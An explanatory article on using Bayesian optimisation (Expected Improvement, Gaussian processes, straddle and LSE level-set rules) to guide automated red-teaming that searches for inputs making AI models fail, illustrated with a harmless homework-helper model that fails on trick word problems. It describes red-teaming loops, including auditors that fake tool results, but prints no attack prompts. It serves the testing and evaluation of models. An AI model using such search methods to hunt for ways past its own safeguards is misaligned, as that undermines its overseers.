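# Expected Improvement and the search for regions of AI failure

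## What does automated red-teaming search for, and how does Bayesian optimisation guide it?

Red-teaming tests an AI system by looking for inputs that make it fail. The failure may be dangerous, such as usable instructions for a crime, or merely wrong, such as a bad answer to a sum. Automated red-teaming uses software for the search, which can run far more tests than a person has time for. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system of this kind, credits Perez and colleagues with showing in 2022 that one language model can write large numbers of adversarial inputs for another.

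Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses that model to pick the next evaluation. This suits red-teaming because every test requires running a large AI model and judging its output. The best-known rule for picking the next test is Expected Improvement, which favours inputs likely to produce a worse failure than any found so far.

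### The loop

In automated red-teaming, software proposes an input, the target model (the AI system under test) produces an output, and a judge scores that output. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. The software uses the scores to choose the next input and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, is an example of automated red-teaming. An "auditor" model converses with the target model, and can fake the results of tool calls or roll the conversation back to try something else. A separate judge model then rates each transcript on Anthropic's scales from 0.0 to 1.0. The loop in *CART* (2026) searches for capability gaps as well as safety breaches, including cases where a model gives worse guidance in one language than in another.

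The loop's benefit comes from its last step. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier methods ran through their test cases by brute force without using past results. One of their experiments drew on a pool of a million candidate utterances with a limit of 20,000 queries, so at most 2% of the pool could reach the target model, and the selection rule determined which utterances those were.

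### Failure scores, thresholds and regions

Each input x has a failure score f(x), the number the judge gives the target model's output, with higher meaning worse. The judge in *CART* instead scores answer quality from 0 for bad to 100 for good, so its scale has to be reversed first. The score depends as much on the judge as on the target. *AdversaBench* accepts a verdict immediately only when all its judges agree, and sends split votes to another model.

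Arithmetic word problems are a useful, harmless example because language models fail on some families of them and easily solve others. One old trick question gives the numbers of sheep and goats on a ship and asks for the captain's age. Another asks how many one-metre planks a man can saw from four planks of 2.5 metres. The correct answer is eight, but a careless solver would say ten. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) coded 7,175 model answers by hand. GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 98% of the time on ordinary problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, and 80% of the time on 39 classic trick problems.

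Failure rates also differ between kinds of trick question, and between models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) rewrote 100 school problems into 4,473 tests in seven families, including paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant sentences, conflicting instructions and questions with no answer. All four models tested noticed when essential information was missing 92–95% of the time. Three of the four flagged an impossible premise only 7–8% of the time, and otherwise did the arithmetic and returned a number. Irrelevant sentences caused errors in gpt-4o-mini but had almost no effect on gemini-2.5-flash. This unevenness matters more here than the exact percentages, which will not hold for current models because the ones tested are now old.

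So take an invented target model, a homework helper, with a judge that scores its answers from 0 (correct, or rightly declined) to 1 (a confident wrong number). Suppose it behaves like this:

| Family of problem | Typical failure score | Share of pupils' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible premise | 0.9 | 2% |
| Cluttered with irrelevant sentences | 0.6 | 15% |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 83% |

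The threshold t is the score at or above which an output counts as a failure. Set t = 0.5. The failure region is then the set of all inputs that reach it:

F(t) = {x : f(x) ≥ t}

Here it consists of two separate pieces, the impossible problems and the cluttered ones. Statisticians call such a set an excursion set or superlevel set. It depends on t, which somebody has to choose. At t = 0.8, the cluttered problems drop out and only the impossible ones remain.

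Extent is the share of inputs that lie in the failure region, and a share needs a weighting. The input weighting p(x) assigns each input a probability or an importance, and

extent = ∫ 1{f(x) ≥ t} p(x) dx

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If p follows what pupils really ask, the homework helper's failure region has an extent of 17%. If a reviewer weights the three families equally, the same region of the same model has an extent of 67%. Neither figure is wrong. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, who tested a neural network that detects runways, weighted each approach by how likely an aircraft was to meet it in operation. Test suites often carry a weighting that nobody chose. Golsefid's has 818 formatting tests and 389 unanswerable questions, largely because those were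 the numbers that survived the validity checks, and any average over the whole suite inherits that mix.

The obvious way to measure extent is to draw inputs at random from p and count the failures. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Sequential design of computer experiments* that estimating a small extent α this way, with a relative error of δ, takes about 1/(δ²α) tests. If two in a thousand inputs cause failures, an error of 10% requires 50,000 tests, or about 35 days at a minute each. This is why researchers are interested in using a statistical model in place of most of the tests.

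### Turning text into points

Such a model needs a way to measure how similar two inputs are. One option is to represent each input as a point in a space defined by a few hand-chosen factors. For word problems, these could be the problem family, the number of irrelevant sentences and the size of the numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) plots accuracy against a single factor, the length of the two numbers a model must add, and finds that frontier models make more mistakes as the numbers grow. Factors like these are easy to interpret, and they describe any region the search finds. However, the search can distinguish inputs only by the factors someone chose to encode.

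The other common way is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. Lee and colleagues used sentence embeddings, as did Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind framework for testing generative models. Where earlier models had already answered the same questions, Huang, Zeng and colleagues also tried treating two questions as similar if the same models tended to fail both. This measures shared difficulty directly, but it requires the earlier models' results.

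Embeddings can handle any text, but they help only to the extent that texts with similar meanings lead to similar failures. The riddle about the captain may have an embedding close to that of a sound problem about sheep and goats, because the two share a topic and nearly all their words.

### Predicting scores that nobody has tested

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any handful of inputs, it treats their unknown scores as jointly normal, with a mean and a covariance. The covariance comes from a kernel k(x, x′), a formula that gives a large value when x and x′ are close together and a small one when they are far apart. A standard choice, which Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes, is

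k(x, x′) = a · exp(−Σⱼ bⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

Here xⱼ is the j-th coordinate of x, a is the variance of the score before any testing, and bⱼ sets how quickly similarity fades along that coordinate. The user normally fits a and the bⱼ to the data.

Now suppose the search has tested n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and observed the scores y₁, …, yₙ. For an untested input x, the Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

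μ(x) = m + c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ r

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The symbols are these:

- m is the prior mean, the score one would guess before testing anything (a constant here, though it can vary with x);
- r is the column of n surprises, yᵢ − m;
- c(x) is the column of n covariances k(x, xᵢ) between the new input and each tested one, and ᵀ turns it into a row;
- K is the n-by-n table of covariances among the tested inputs;
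- s² is the variance of the noise in a score, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently twice and a judge may waver;
- I is the identity matrix, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse.

The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a correction, which depends most on tests of inputs similar to the one being predicted. The inverse matrix keeps near-duplicate tests from counting twice. The predicted variance is the prior variance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the tests.

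In a noise-free example, the homework helper has a prior mean of 0.2 and a prior standard deviation of 0.3, and the captain problem has just scored 0.9. A second impossible problem has a correlation of 0.8 with it, so its predicted mean rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76 and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.18. A cluttered problem has a correlation of only 0.1, so its predicted mean rises only to 0.27 and its standard deviation stays at almost 0.30.

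These predictions also give the chance that an input lies in the failure region:

P(f(x) ≥ t) = Φ((μ(x) − t)/σ(x))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With t = 0.5 the second impossible problem comes out at 93% and the cluttered one at 22%. The cluttered problem would in fact score 0.6, so it is a failure too. The Gaussian process has had no evidence of that yet, and its wide standard deviation reflects the lack.

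The variance formula doesn't include any observed scores, so as long as the kernel and noise settings stay fixed, the uncertainty left after a test depends only on where the test was. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) use this in *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* to work out in advance how a candidate test might change the map of a region.

These assumptions may not hold when the function is a language model's behaviour. Frazier describes Bayesian optimisation as best suited to continuous functions with up to about 20 dimensions and a few hundred evaluations. Text embeddings usually have far more dimensions, and a one-word edit can flip a model's answer. Many judges also return only pass or fail, so their scores are far from normally distributed. Moss and colleagues fit the Gaussian process on a transformed scale and then map its predictions back to between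 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues use the normal model even for pass-or-fail scores because it gives exact formulas. They also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which often did worse.

### Choosing the next test

The acquisition function is a formula that uses the Gaussian process's predictions to give every untested input a value. The search then tests the input with the highest value. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial, describes an input's value as the benefit of evaluating that point. Calculating it takes little compute because it requires only the Gaussian process, without running the target model.

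In Frazier's outline, a full search begins with a batch of tests spread across the space. It then alternates between updating the Gaussian process and testing the point where the acquisition function is highest. With text, a point in embedding space does not directly give a sentence to test, so Lee and colleagues choose from a pool of ready-made inputs and, in one version, replace words in the chosen ones. Huang and colleagues can also show promising examples to a language model and ask it to write a harder one.

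With the same data and the same Gaussian process, the choice of acquisition function can change which of the two untested problems the search tries next. A common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, is μ(x) + λσ(x), where λ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. With λ = 2, the second impossible problem scores 1.12 and the cluttered problem 0.87, so the search stays with impossible premises. It would choose the cluttered problem only if λ were above about 4, or if the acquisition function used σ(x) alone. Expected Improvement instead uses the expected amount by which a new test will exceed the incumbent, the highest failure score observed so far.

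### Four things a red team may want to know

There is no best acquisition function in general, because people run these searches to learn different things:

- The worst failure is the input with the highest f(x), together with that score.
- Whether any failure exists is a yes-or-no matter, which a single input with f(x) ≥ t settles.
- How often failures occur is the extent of the failure region under a stated input weighting.
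- Where failures lie and how far they extend is the region F(t) itself, piece by piece, with the extent of each piece.

The homework helper's worst failure is on an impossible problem, which scores about 0.9. It fails on 17% of pupils' questions, and these failures fall into two families, one covering 2% of questions and the other 15%.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft have made similar distinctions for years. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates finding any failure, which it calls falsification, from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. The most likely failure is the one with the greatest p(x), which need not be the most severe. Moss and colleagues also aim to characterise every failure region, so that developers can see what to fix. *Failure Probability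 Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

Anyone who knows the whole failure region and the input weighting can work out whether failures exist and how often they occur, but not how bad the worst one is. Knowing that failures exist and how often they occur doesn't identify the region, since a 17% failure rate could come from cluttered problems, impossible ones or a thin scatter of both. Red-teaming papers often pursue several aims at once. Lee and colleagues want as many diverse failures as the budget allows, while Huang and colleagues want both an average score and the failure region.

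A limited budget still forces a choice, because a test used to confirm how bad the captain problem is cannot also check the cluttered ones. The dispute is over which of the four aims the acquisition function should serve.

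## What does Expected Improvement reward, and when does it neglect other failures?

Expected Improvement (EI) serves the first of these aims, finding the worst failure. It gives no credit for a score at or below the incumbent, so a new kind of failure that is milder than the worst one found so far gets no credit, even if it affects far more people.

How much this matters depends on how long a search stays near the worst failure. Mathematicians have proved opposite results under different conditions.

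### Origin and formula

The Vilnius school of global optimisation, led by Mockus, developed EI in the 1970s. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, traces it to a 1974 paper and adds that the computers of the time could not run the method in full. EI became popular after Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, found an efficient way to use it. They had engineering problems in mind, where simulating one car crash could take twenty hours. Their algorithm is the loop that Frazier outlines, with EI as the acquisition function. It begins with about ten tests per input dimension and stops when the highest EI falls below 1% of the best value so far.

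Bull derives the rule from a simplified decision problem in which the search ends after one more test and then reports the worst failure it has found. The best final test is the one that raises the incumbent most on average. A search that uses EI chooses every test as if it were the last, so it never picks a test because the result would help it choose later ones.

To get the formula, write f⁺ for the incumbent. The Gaussian process predicts that f(x) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so f(x) = μ + σu, where u is a standard normal variable. The improvement is

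I = max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)

Now let z = (μ − f⁺)/σ. This is the distance from the incumbent up to the predicted mean, in standard deviations, and it is negative when the prediction lies below the incumbent. Then f(x) − f⁺ = σ(z + u), which is positive only when u > −z. Averaging over those values of u gives

EI = σ ∫ (z + u) φ(u) du, with u running from −z to ∞

where φ is the density of the standard normal. The integral has two parts. The first is z times the chance that u exceeds −z, which is zΦ(z). The second is the integral of uφ(u), which comes to φ(z). So

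EI = σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)]

Jones and colleagues give the same formula with the signs reversed, because they were minimising. They also show that, in the present notation, EI rises with μ at the rate Φ(z) and with σ at the rate φ(z). Both rates are always positive, so EI rewards uncertainty and a search that uses it explores. Uncertainty counts for relatively more when the prediction is far below the incumbent. At z = −0.4, an extra 0.01 of σ raises EI about as much as an extra 0.01 of μ, and at z = −2 it raises EI more than twice as much.

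The formula for EI doesn't include the failure threshold t, so if a red team raises t from 0.5 to 0.8, the failure region changes but EI selects the same tests.

### Two candidates

Suppose the search on the homework helper is partway through, with a threshold of 0.5 and an incumbent of 0.90, and must choose between two untested problems. Candidate A is near the known peak. It might be another riddle with an impossible premise, worded much like the one about the captain. Candidate B is in an untested area, perhaps among the cluttered problems.

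| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean μ | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| z | −0.4 | −2 |
| Chance of being a failure (0.5 or more) | almost 100% | 75% |
| Chance of beating the incumbent | 34% | 2.3% |
| EI | 0.0115 | 0.0013 |

The formula gives 0.05 × (0.3683 − 0.4 × 0.3446) = 0.0115 for A and 0.15 × (0.0540 − 2 × 0.0228) = 0.0013 for B. A's EI is nine times as high, so the search tests A, even though A is already almost certain to be a failure and B has a three-in-four chance of being a new one. If B were tested and scored the 0.60 that the Gaussian process predicts, the improvement would be zero. With its mean unchanged, B would need a standard deviation of about 0.24 to match A's EI.

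The preference for A doesn't last, because every test near A makes A's score more predictable. If nearby tests cut A's standard deviation to 0.01 without changing its mean, A's EI falls to about 0.0001, far below B's. If scores were free of noise, a single test of a near-duplicate of A could do this, provided the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 given the earlier tests.

Jones and colleagues show the same switch on a curve with one input. After five tests, EI was highest at an input of 2.8, close to the best point found so far. After a test there, EI was highest at 8.8, where the prediction was much less certain. They also tried their algorithm on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two inputs and three equally good optima. After 21 initial tests, the next three tests, chosen by EI, essentially found all three optima.

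So EI can find several separate peaks if they are equally high. But the cluttered problems typically score only 0.6, so EI gives a reason to test them only while one of them might still beat 0.90. As a moderate failure becomes more certain, its EI falls. For example, suppose further tests in the wider area leave B's mean at 0.60 but reduce its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10. The chance that B is a failure rises from 75% to 84%, but its EI falls by a factor of 33.

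### Does the search get everywhere in the end?

Jones and colleagues conjectured that, with unlimited tests, their algorithm would test points arbitrarily close to every point in the search space. If so, it would eventually find every failure region that covers a solid patch of the space.

Vazquez and Bect (2007) proved a version of this by contradiction in *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm*. In a bounded space, an endless series of tests must cluster somewhere. The next score there becomes almost fully predictable and cannot be expected to beat the incumbent, so EI shrinks to zero. If the search never tested near some point, that point's standard deviation and EI would each stay above a fixed positive level. Its EI would eventually exceed the EI within the cluster, and the search would have tested it, which contradicts the assumption.

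The proof requires noise-free scores and a fixed kernel that is known in advance. The function must either be a random draw from the Gaussian process or belong to a class of functions that the kernel defines. The kernel must also have what Vazquez and Bect call the No-Empty-Ball property, which means that uncertainty at a point vanishes only if tests come arbitrarily close to it. The Matérn kernels, a popular family that allows for fairly rough functions, have this property. The squared-exponential kernel from the previous section lacks it because it assumes functions so smooth that endless tests in one small patch would, in principle, determine the function everywhere.

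Yarotsky (2011), in *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement*, showed that this can trap a search. The example is a smooth bump on the interval from −1 to 1, and the search starts exactly at its peak, at 0. The next tests are at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and by the tenth the distance from the peak is below 10⁻⁴³. The tests never fill the interval, so EI would never find a second, higher peak added in one of the gaps. Yarotsky warns against reading too much into this, because the example has only one dimension, it concerns what happens after endless tests, and mixing in some tests from a fixed sequence that fills the space would fix the problem.

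Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, then proved that such traps have probability zero if there is no noise and the function is a draw from the Gaussian process used in the search. Under those conditions, an EI search finds the true maximum with probability one for any Gaussian process with continuous functions, including the squared-exponential kind. Their proof treats EI as a way of reducing one uncertainty, the expected gap between the true maximum and the incumbent. Uncertainty about anything else, such as how many inputs score above 0.5, matters only through its effect on that gap.

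They also point out that their result gives only weak support for EI, because any fixed sequence of tests that fills the space has the same guarantee. The support is even weaker for a finite pool of prompts. Without noise, a tested prompt has an EI of zero and an untested one has a positive EI, so the search will test the whole pool if it runs long enough. But Lee and colleagues could test at most 2% of their pool.

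Bull's convergence rates indicate how long the wait could be. For a fixed kernel and a function that is at least moderately smooth, the gap between the best score found and the true optimum shrinks, in the worst case, at least as fast as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tests and d the number of dimensions. Halving that bound takes 2^d times as many tests, or four times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. The search converges faster than this on most functions, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for text embeddings, which can have hundreds of dimensions.

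### When the search estimates its own settings

Users rarely fix the kernel in advance. They re-estimate its settings from the scores as the search goes on, as Jones and colleagues recommend. Bull proved that re-estimating them can stop an EI search from ever finding the optimum.

The problem comes from how the overall variance, a in the previous section's kernel, is estimated. The standard estimate divides a measure of the variation in the scores by the number of tests. For the functions that Bull considers, this measure is at most a fixed R², so after n tests the estimated standard deviation is at most R/√n. After 10,000 tests, it is at most a hundredth of R. The Gaussian process's uncertainty therefore shrinks even in areas with no tests, and EI there falls towards zero. For any kernel of finite smoothness, Bull constructs functions on which the search never converges to the optimum, with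 a probability as close to one as desired.

These functions look ordinary. The one Bull draws has completely flat stretches, which a Gaussian process treats as having zero probability. A good AI system may produce a similar function. If the homework helper scores almost exactly 0.1 on 83% of questions, most early tests will show almost no variation, and the estimated variance will be small just when it is most important to search further.

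Bull offers two remedies. Leaving out the division by n restores convergence. Choosing an input at random every so often, say once in ten or once in a hundred tests, also brings the worst-case convergence rate close to the best possible. Both remedies are easy to add to existing software, but neither changes what EI rewards, although the random tests yield a small unbiased sample of the space.

### Noisy scores and the same few inputs

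Most of these theorems assume that testing the same input twice gives the same score. Scores from language models are noisy, so repeating a test can be useful. The noise also makes the incumbent uncertain, since the highest observed score may be high only by chance. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) studies how the choice of incumbent affects the search, and *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) derives convergence rates for the noisy case.

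When test results are noisy, EI can be too greedy even for finding the worst failure. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (Qin, Klabjan and Russo, 2017) studies a search over a finite list of options, such as five prompts. Each test returns the option's true mean plus normal noise. The options are independent, so testing one gives no information about the others. The aim is to identify with confidence the option with the highest mean. The paper's version of EI uses the highest predicted mean as the incumbent instead of the highest observed score.

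Under this version the current leader has z = 0, so its EI is about 0.4σ, which falls slowly as tests accumulate. The runner-up's EI falls far faster because it depends on the tail of the normal distribution. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the true gap between the two is 1, and the predicted means are already correct, the runner-up gets its third test only after the leader has had about 250, and its fifth after nearly 9,000. This fits a theorem by Ryzhov, cited by Qin and colleagues, that the number of tests EI gives to all the other options grows only as the logarithm of the total.

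Their remedy, top-two expected improvement, tosses a coin before each test. On heads it tests the option with the highest EI, as usual. On tails it tests the option with the largest expected improvement over that one, and it takes the uncertainty of both into account:

v(i, j) = s[φ(w) + wΦ(w)], with s = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) and w = (μᵢ − μⱼ)/s

Here j is the first choice and i is a possible challenger. Qin and colleagues compared the two rules on three sets of five options with a noise level of 1. They counted the tests each rule needed to reach 95% confidence about the best option, averaged over 100 runs:

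| True means | EI | Top-two EI |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 238.5 | 14.6 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 384.7 | 16.7 |
| 2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1,525.4 | 24.4 |

The improvement is large, but the aim is still to identify the maximum. By Qin and colleagues' formula for the long-run split, the top-two rule in the first row gives half its tests to the leader, about 45% to the runner-up and about 1.5% to each of the other three. Even if all five prompts were failures, the rule would use nearly all its tests to determine which of two was worse. Qin and colleagues expect, but did not test, that with correlated inputs their rule would shift tests from the current peak towards promising areas that EI explores too little.

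### Capped and pass-or-fail scores

Many judges use a scale with a maximum, such as 1.0. Once a test scores 1.0, the search has found the worst possible score. However, a normal distribution has no upper limit, so the Gaussian process still assigns some probability to scores above 1.0, and EI remains positive for every uncertain input.

Suppose a test elsewhere scores 1.0 and the predictions for A and B stay the same. A's EI drops to 0.00014 and B's to 0.00018, so B becomes the next test. This switch is accidental, because if A's predicted mean had been 0.92 instead of 0.88, its EI would be 0.0012 and A would rank well ahead of B. In both cases the ranking depends entirely on scores above 1.0, which the judge cannot give. These impossible scores matter less before any test reaches 1.0. With the incumbent at 0.90, they account for about 8% of A's EI and 44% of B's.

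*Respecting the limit* (2024) makes the obvious correction of leaving out the impossible scores, using a truncated form of EI for problems where the user knows a bound on the best value. Truncated EI makes sense while the incumbent is short of the bound. Once the incumbent reaches it, truncated EI is zero everywhere and can't rank the remaining inputs. A red team should stop at that point if it wants only the worst score. Otherwise, it needs another acquisition function.

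Some methods count the impossible scores by design. *Knowing The What But Not The Where in Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes a version of EI that uses the known maximum as the incumbent from the start. Every improvement it counts is then impossible, but the formula still favours inputs with predictions close to the maximum. This can help the search locate a maximum it has not yet found.

The problem arises sooner with a pass-or-fail judge. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, the first failure raises the incumbent to the maximum score. The search may run into trouble even before it finds a failure. Bull notes that EI is zero everywhere if all scores so far are equal and the search estimates its variance from them. A search that has seen only passes then has no basis for choosing its next test, and Bull suggests picking at random until the scores differ.

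After the first failure, EI can still produce a workable order for testing inputs. Suppose an input near known failures has a predicted mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while one in an unexplored area has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With the incumbent at 1, their EIs are 0.0083 and 0.0034, so the search stays near the known failures. Once the first input's standard deviation falls to 0.05, its EI is 0.0004 and the search moves to the unexplored area. This switch is sensible, but its timing depends on the shape of the normal distribution's tail, not on anything the red team wants to know.

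A single pass-or-fail result differs from the chance that a prompt causes a failure. A prompt that fails one time in five will sometimes fail on its first test, and this should not make it the worst possible prompt. If the failure score means the chance of failing, the search can use the highest predicted mean as its incumbent, as Qin and colleagues do, and improvement remains possible. Their guarantees assume normally distributed noise, which pass-or-fail results do not have. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theory of top-two methods to scores between fixed limits.

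### How long the neglect lasts

With exact scores and a smooth function, EI may leave the known peak after a handful of tests. Noise keeps it there longer. For B to overtake A, A's standard deviation has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.018, if A's mean and the incumbent stay the same. When each score has noise with standard deviation s, n direct tests of A reduce its variance to

1/(1/0.05² + n/s²)

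This means 7 tests if s is 0.05 and 26 if s is 0.1. With pass-or-fail verdicts on a problem that the model gets wrong 88% of the time, s is about 0.32, which means about 270 tests. All of those tests would go to one problem that was almost certainly a failure from the start. Tests of similar problems would count toward the total if the Gaussian process models them as closely related. Where small changes of wording greatly affect the results, each variant needs its own tests.

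EI can also have the opposite fault, which *Co-Learning Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes as "over-exploration". Late in a search, when the Gaussian process expects no improvement anywhere, EI keeps selecting inputs with high uncertainty and poor predicted scores. The paper attributes both faults to inaccurate predictions, especially around the true optimum. A better Gaussian process would therefore help a search for the worst failure, but it would not make EI reward a failure that scores 0.6.

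That limit is clearest after the search has tested B. Suppose B scores 0.60, and a neighbour of B has a predicted mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The neighbour is almost 98% likely to be a failure, but its mean is six standard deviations below the incumbent, so its EI is only about 8 × 10⁻¹². *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) notes that EI can fall to zero in this way over large parts of a search space. The red team now knows of one cluttered problem that causes a failure, but not whether such failures affect 1% of pupils' questions or 15%. A search that uses EI won't return to the area around B to find out until a new record is just as unlikely everywhere else.

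How soon that happens depends on the budget and the search space. With two or three well-chosen factors, little noise and a few hundred tests, an EI search may cover enough ground to find a moderate failure region anyway. With a large pool of prompts, noisy verdicts and enough budget to test only a small part of the pool, it probably won't. A red team could check how widely its tests have spread with the two measures proposed in *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), though the paper's experiments cover only continuous spaces, not collections of text.

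## How do searches aimed at the failure boundary choose the next test?

To find out how far the cluttered failures extend, a search has to classify each input by whether its score reaches the threshold t, a task called level-set estimation. A test is most useful where this classification is uncertain, either near the failure boundary, where the score crosses t, or in areas that the search has hardly visited. Testing another input that the AI will almost certainly fail adds little, however high the score.

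In *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005) faced this problem in cosmology. They wanted to find every combination of values for seven cosmological parameters that fitted measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Each simulation took about three minutes. They warned that finding one optimum and searching around it does not work in general, because several separate regions may lie above the threshold.

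### The straddle rule

Bryan and colleagues found that if a search always tests the input that the Gaussian process is most likely to have put on the wrong side of the threshold t, it keeps testing around the first piece of boundary it finds. This happens because an input whose predicted mean is exactly t has a 50% chance of being misclassified, whether its standard deviation is 0.1 or 0.001. Always testing the input with the highest standard deviation instead spreads tests over the whole space, including places where the score is nowhere near t.

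Their straddle rule combines the two. It tests the input with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − t|

The first term increases with uncertainty, and the second subtracts the distance between the prediction and the threshold. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the score is positive when the 95% interval for f(x) includes t. A negative score means the chance of misclassifying the input is below 2.5%.

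Here are the two candidates from the homework helper again, with a third, C, whose predicted mean is exactly at the threshold of 0.5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean μ | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chance of being a failure | almost 100% | 75% | 50% |
| EI (incumbent 0.90) | 0.0115 | 0.0013 | 0.0000007 |
| Straddle score (threshold 0.5) | −0.282 | 0.194 | 0.196 |

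For A the sum is 1.96 × 0.05 − 0.38 = −0.282, and for B it is 1.96 × 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.194, so the straddle rule picks B, whereas EI picks A. The straddle rule does not penalize high scores in themselves. If the red team raised the threshold to 0.85, the sums would be 0.068 for A and 0.044 for B, and the search would test A because it would then be unclear whether A counts as a failure.

Because of the 1.96, a negative straddle score means that an input has less than a 5% chance of being on the opposite side of the threshold from its prediction. Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning*, used the straddle rule to teach a robot to pour and scoop. They wanted the full range of pours that work, since the best one may be out of the robot's reach in a particular kitchen. They say that an input with a negative score has less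 than a 5% chance of being in the level set, but this is true only of inputs predicted to be below the threshold. A's score is negative because A is almost certainly in the set.

### Mapping failures and collecting them

C ranks narrowly above B, although it is less likely to fail. The straddle rule ranks the three candidates in reverse order of their chances of failing, which is sensible for mapping the failure boundary but poor for collecting failures.

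Suppose B is a word problem with five irrelevant sentences and C is a similar problem with only one. Testing C helps show how many irrelevant sentences it takes to confuse the homework helper. A pass is as informative as a failure, because either result shifts the estimated boundary. But a red team that needs examples of failures, perhaps to retrain the model on them, should test A first and then B. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, by Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), distinguishes mapping a boundary from "active search", which aims to test as many members of one class as possible.

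A boundary search deliberately picks inputs that could go either way, so many of its tests will pass. Its success rate at causing failures will therefore look worse than that of a search that stays near A. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the target model fails in use.

### How well the straddle rule works

Bryan and colleagues compared selection rules on three artificial functions. They counted the tests each rule needed before the model put 99% of a set of check points on the correct side of the threshold, or 95% for the function with four inputs:

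| Rule | Smooth, two inputs | With jumps, two inputs | Smooth, four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest chance of misclassification | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Highest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Entropy × variance | 117 | 1,621 | 1,210 |
| Chance of misclassification × standard deviation | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

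Entropy is another measure of doubt about the classification, and on its own it selects the same tests as the chance of misclassification. The straddle rule was fastest on only one of the three functions. The three rules that combine doubt with uncertainty performed similarly on the smooth functions, and all beat random choice by a wide margin. So combining doubt with uncertainty seems to matter more than the exact formula.

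*Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) describes a later rule that divides σ by the distance |μ − t| instead of subtracting that distance, as the straddle rule does. The search tests the input with the highest σ/max(ε, |μ − t|), where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, any input predicted at exactly t would have an infinite score and the search would get stuck on it. The choice of ε can also change which input is tested next. With ε at 0.05, C scores 2 and B scores 1.5, but with ε at 0.10, C's score drops to 1 and B ranks first.

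These rules work best with a graded score. In the cosmology problem, Bryan and colleagues modelled each simulation's squared error instead of its confidence level, because the confidence level was zero for most simulations and could not distinguish poor fits from terrible ones. A pass-or-fail judge loses the same information. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) derived rules for yes-or-no results in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. In their benchmarks, rules based on a test's effect on the whole model performed better.

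### The LSE algorithm

The straddle rule says which input to test next, but not when to stop or how far to trust the map. Gotovos and colleagues added both in an algorithm they called LSE, short for level set estimation. It works on a finite pool of inputs, all of which start as undecided, and repeats four steps:

1. For each undecided input, compute the interval from μ − mσ to μ + mσ, where m is a chosen multiplier. Keep only the part that overlaps all the earlier intervals for that input, so that the interval can shrink but never grow.
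2. Classify the input as above the threshold if the whole interval is higher than t − ε, and as below if none of it is higher than t + ε. Here ε is the error in the score that the user will tolerate. A classified input is never reconsidered.
3. Among the inputs still undecided, test the one with the greatest ambiguity. This is the smaller of two distances, from t up to the top of the interval and from t down to the bottom.
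4. Update the Gaussian process with the result.

The algorithm stops when nothing is undecided.

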